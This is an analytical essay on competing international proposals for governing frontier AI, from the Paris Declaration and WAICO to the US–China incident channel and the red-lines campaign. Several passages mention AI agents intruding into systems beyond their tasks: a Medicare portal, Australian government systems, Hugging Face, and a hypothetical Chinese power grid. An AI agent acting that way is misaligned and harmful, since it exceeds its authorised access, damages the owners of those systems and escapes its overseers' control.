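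The request for an institution goes furthest, but its wording is cautious. An institution could "enable" verification just by publishing methods for it, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors. The call does not define the thresholds or specify what governments should do after they convene. Unlike the proposal to certify countries, it includes no trade penalty for ignoring the standards.

Somebody would also have to tell the institution that a model had crossed a threshold. A developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and METR saw Anthropic's evidence about Anthropic's progress only because the company allowed it. The institution would therefore depend on the governments that have power over the developers, and the two most important, the United States and China, did not sign. Britain, France, India, Japan, Russia and every Latin American country were also missing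 from the first list of signatories.

The signatories have some leverage because they include Germany, Spain and other EU members, and frontier developers want access to the EU market. These countries could make access conditional on meeting the institution's standards. The call does not suggest this, and the EU can already restrict access under its AI Act, so a new institution would matter most for countries too small to impose such conditions alone.

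### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the resulting text: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

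The declaration, also known as the Paris Call, describes the risks of frontier models as inherently global but leaves safety standards to national bodies. The signatories promise to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. Japanese and British authorities could therefore require different tests of the same model. Both could recognise a common standard if one existed, but nothing obliges them to. The promise adds little to what Anthropic and OpenAI must do in the United States, because no federal authority there sets binding safety standards for frontier models.

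The signatories would share testing methods more than rules. They plan a common framework for evaluating models and a public collection of results in a standard format, without the sensitive details. A government without its own laboratory could then compare models using other countries' tests. The signatories also recognise the value of a shared classification of incidents, but they commit only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

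One of the companies' more specific promises is to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That promise would cover an unreleased agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The declaration acknowledges the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but it does not require developers of open-weight models to do anything about it.

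Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no limit on acceptable risk, no deadline and no penalty, and its request that developers support outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate". A company could decide that an evaluation was inappropriate and still claim to have complied.

However, voluntary promises can prepare the way for regulation, as those from the Seoul summit did for the EU's Code of Practice. The governments in Paris also recognised a need for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Australia lacked such a law when OpenAI's agent entered its systems. Each country would still have to write its own law, so a victim's chance of compensation would depend on where the developer and the victim were.

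### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to seek a single set of global AI standards through the G20, which already includes the United States and China. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to do so, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" in a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

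The G20 also includes India, Brazil, South Africa, the EU and the African Union, so it represents more of the world than the Paris signatories do, and it is much smaller than the UN. But it has no permanent secretariat, and its leaders' declarations normally require consensus and are not legally binding. When the American government boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other members issued a declaration without it. Britain could proceed without the United States in 2027, but the resulting compact would leave out the country with the most frontier developers.

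Human oversight should be the easiest theme to agree on, since almost no government openly favours AI that escapes human control. Independent checks will be harder, because countries would have to agree on who may enter an American or Chinese laboratory. Britain also has a credibility problem, because it has no general AI statute and so could be asking other countries to accept checks that its own law does not require.

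### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's proposal is the only one of the four with a founding treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also names Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and reports that 10 African and 12 Asian countries signed.

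Eight more countries, including Georgia, Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The membership overlaps with that of other groups. For example, Kazakhstan's president also signed the September call.

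According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and equitable. Official summaries mention no power to inspect laboratories, limit training or punish a member, and no separate clause on sovereignty, though the Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states.

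Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). On this description, members would share training and technology, and perhaps coordinate their rules, but each would keep full control of its own developers.

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, would give the organisation much more authority. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Huang proposes minimum standards for the safety and transparency of civilian AI, compliance monitoring and a way to settle disputes. Governments would begin with a framework convention and add stricter protocols as they reached agreement, much as they did to protect the ozone layer. Richer members would pay into a fund for technology transfer, and a facility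 for evaluating frontier models would have its own voting rules. Governments would keep "domestic policy space" beyond the minimum standards.

WAICO is mainly a body for distributing benefits, but under Huang's design it could enforce standards by giving computing power or technology only to members that met them. A poor country might have good reason to comply, but China would be paying for much of the benefit, so the threat of losing it would put little pressure on China. Other countries might also hesitate to let an organisation based in Shanghai examine their models.

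| Proposal | What it would make common | What would stay national | What would compel anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Standards, verification methods and emergency meetings on frontier AI | Everything else, and possibly the inspections | Nothing specified |
| Paris Declaration | Testing methods, published results and types of incident | Safety standards and oversight | National law, where it exists, and companies' reputations |
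| Manchester Compact | Principles on oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Probably all legislation and enforcement | No legal means within the G20 |
| WAICO | Training, technology and cooperation on rules | Apparently all regulation of developers | Nothing announced, though it could withhold benefits |

### Why the United States objects

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as the Center on International Cooperation describes it. Most of the proposals for common rules there came from people outside government. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what four of them requested:

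- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
- OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for warning governments about new threats.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments.
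- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed that companies share full records of what their agents do. Delangue also warned against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and countries.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global governance structure. This was already US policy. A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

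The American government's main argument is economic. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. He was speaking at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to building every part of the technology at home. Under this definition, a country would be sovereign if it could contribute to new inventions in partnership with other free-market economies.

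The administration also distrusts the organisations that would write the rules. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 objected that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. These objections are serious because a global body could spread a mistaken rule everywhere, and one that needed Chinese and Russian consent might protect surveillance more readily than free speech. American developers also lead the industry, so a common limit on frontier AI would restrict them before most others.

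These arguments are strongest against a body with authority over all AI and much weaker against a narrow duty to monitor agents or report incidents, which need not involve any cultural agenda. Kratsios told allies they could share in the technology's benefits, but Australia had just learned that a country can be harmed by it without having any say over the developer. President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

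### What China wants from the United Nations

China supports international rules but wants governments to write them at the UN. In the September debate, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, action against terrorists who misuse AI, and human control over final military decisions. He also wanted countries to coordinate their technical standards and give developing countries a stronger voice.

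Fu's other theme was freedom from American pressure. Fu said every country has the right to choose its AI products according to its own needs and the market. Fu also criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides, saying they would split technical standards and hold back smaller countries. In another Security Council debate on 24 November, Fu opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and using a technological advantage to violate another state's sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

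China has commercial and strategic reasons for this position too. American export controls limit its access to chips, and its developers compete abroad mainly with open-weight models, which Fu encouraged other countries to support. The UN also suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. This self-interest does not make the complaint about exclusion wrong, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to accept limits written by the countries that withhold them.

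It is unclear how much outside scrutiny China would accept. The framework "with broad consensus" that Fu called for could mean minimum rules with inspections or a list of principles. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That is more than the United States offers, but China has not publicly invited foreign inspectors into its frontier laboratories.

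### How both powers use national choice

American and Chinese officials both present their positions as a defence of other countries' freedom. Helberg says a sovereign country can join free-market partners without building everything itself. Fu says a sovereign country can buy whatever AI it likes without joining a bloc. In practice, a country that follows Helberg's advice is more likely to buy American technology, while Fu's advice would keep markets open to Chinese models.

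Neither government applies the principle consistently. China requires public chatbots to pass a political review and can block foreign ones that break its rules, so the choice belongs to the state rather than the user. The United States restricts which countries can buy its best chips, has threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, and objects when the EU's own choices cost American companies money.

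The two governments' arguments also share a gap, because neither Helberg's nor Fu's version of sovereignty deals with the fact that one country's choice on frontier safety can override everyone else's. A right to choose AI products protects a country from pressure to buy or refuse a particular model, but not from a dangerous model released by another country. Kenya may choose a Chinese model over an American one and still be attacked by someone using either. Both governments could, without contradicting themselves, accept a great deal of national choice on content, education or public services.

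### The channel for AI incidents

Presidents Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed on limited cooperation at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. The two governments will set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents and discuss risks and benefits, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November and agreed to prepare a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

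The announcements did not specify what counts as an incident, how soon one side must tell the other, which officials would answer, or whether the channel covers private companies' systems as well as military ones. By early December there was no clear public account of what the November dialogue had produced.

The omissions matter because a channel is useful only if the people responsible know when to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Without a specific duty like this, a government may prefer silence. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, although the two countries had a telephone link for such occasions.

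Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid during a research task. China might take it for a deliberate attack. The American government could prevent retaliation by promptly telling China that the agent belonged to a private company and that nobody had ordered the intrusion, if China believed the message. But the American government could send that message only if it knew about the intrusion. Like a duty to notify, the channel therefore needs domestic rules on monitoring and reporting in both countries, even if neither lets the other inspect its laboratories.

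The channel gives the two governments a shared way to communicate and leaves everything else to them. Their main incentive to use it is that both would lose from a conflict neither intended, which may be enough for them to warn each other honestly about accidents. That incentive would do less to make a government admit that it deliberately broke into the other's systems. Other countries might not be told anything, even though an agent that entered a Chinese grid might enter a Vietnamese one just as easily.

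### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The UN already has two bodies that every member can use. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual global dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military matters. The experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. Governments use the dialogue to discuss that evidence and compare their rules. Meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

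The panel cannot order tests or demand a company's records, so it depends mostly on published research and what developers volunteer. It could still reduce governments' disagreement about how large the danger is, which is one of the main obstacles to binding rules. A government that doubts a rival's warning may be more willing to believe scientists from many countries. Just before the General Assembly's debates, the panel gave all UN members the same account of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

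When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the panel has no enforcement power, the United States seems to object to more than enforcement. The vote also shows that the UN can create an advisory body over American opposition, as long as the body does not need American secrets to do its job.

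The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions, the US–China channel and the UN's processes might eventually converge. This could happen if the panel recommended a definition of an AI incident. The Paris signatories could then use it in their reporting, and the United States and China in their channel, without any of them accepting a new authority.

### What developing countries asked for

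AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five in the debate four years earlier. Many speakers were as concerned about access to AI as about control of it. African, Asian and Latin American governments hold different positions, but many want computing power, training for their own experts, and a part in writing the rules.

At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, most African governments endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for the continent's AI, including computing power and skills. Leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies met in Brazil that July and called for AI governance centred on the UN, fair access for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty. India made wider access to AI a theme of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

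Countries that want access to AI are not necessarily less concerned about its dangers. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned the Security Council that hesitation today could lead to a catastrophe tomorrow. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call for governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. No Latin American country was an original signatory of either. Brazil did sign the WAICO agreement, which promises practical help and is closer to what Brazil had asked for.

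The demands for access and safety conflict most over open-weight models. A university in Dar es Salaam can download one, adapt it to Swahili and keep using it even if the developer or its government later decides to restrict access. Online access to an American model costs money and can end without notice. A common rule that kept the most dangerous weights private would protect Tanzania too, but it would make the university more dependent on foreign companies. Tanzania could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to a safe version, or for computing power, in return for accepting the rule, much as developing countries received money under the ozone treaty.

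Countries need more than a seat at an annual debate to have a voice in the rules. The September call would give every region access to "trusted evaluation", but someone has to decide whose evaluation to trust. If American, British and Chinese institutes design all the tests, the tests may miss failures in Hausa or Quechua, or dangers to a hospital that runs on old software. Developing countries could contribute test cases and examiners even without a frontier developer. They would also need votes on where to set the thresholds, since they would bear the consequences if the thresholds were wrong.

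### The deadline for red lines

The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025. The campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed at the start. CeSIA, which criticised the Paris Declaration, was one of the organisers.

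The campaign left governments to choose the final list of prohibitions but offered examples, including giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval or that people cannot shut down. It also asked for strong enforcement. A short list is compatible with federated governance because it would leave countries free to differ on everything else. But countries' values also affect what they will agree to prohibit. In the case of mass surveillance, a government that considers its cameras necessary for public order will not accept that they cross a red line.

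With less than four weeks left, governments had not concluded such an agreement and were very unlikely to meet the deadline. The September call is only for them to explore an institution, the Paris Declaration contains no shared limits, and the talks on autonomous weapons will continue until at least 2028. The fifteen-month timeline was always ambitious. The supporters of the landmine treaty were about as fast, but they went ahead without the major military powers, and leaving those powers out would defeat the purpose of most red lines for frontier AI.

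Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is the most likely starting point. Nearly every country has already joined the 1972 convention that bans the weapons themselves, so the rule would conflict little with their values. It might not need a new treaty either. In 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to pass and enforce laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each government wrote its own legislation, and a small committee reviews their reports. A similar resolution could require every state to make its developers test whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons before they release it.

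A Security Council resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Some governments complained in 2004 that the Council was acting as a world legislature, and governments without a seat could do so again. Compliance with the 2004 resolution has been uneven because many countries lacked the staff to carry it out. An AI resolution would face the same difficulty unless it came with the training and testing equipment that developing countries have been asking for.
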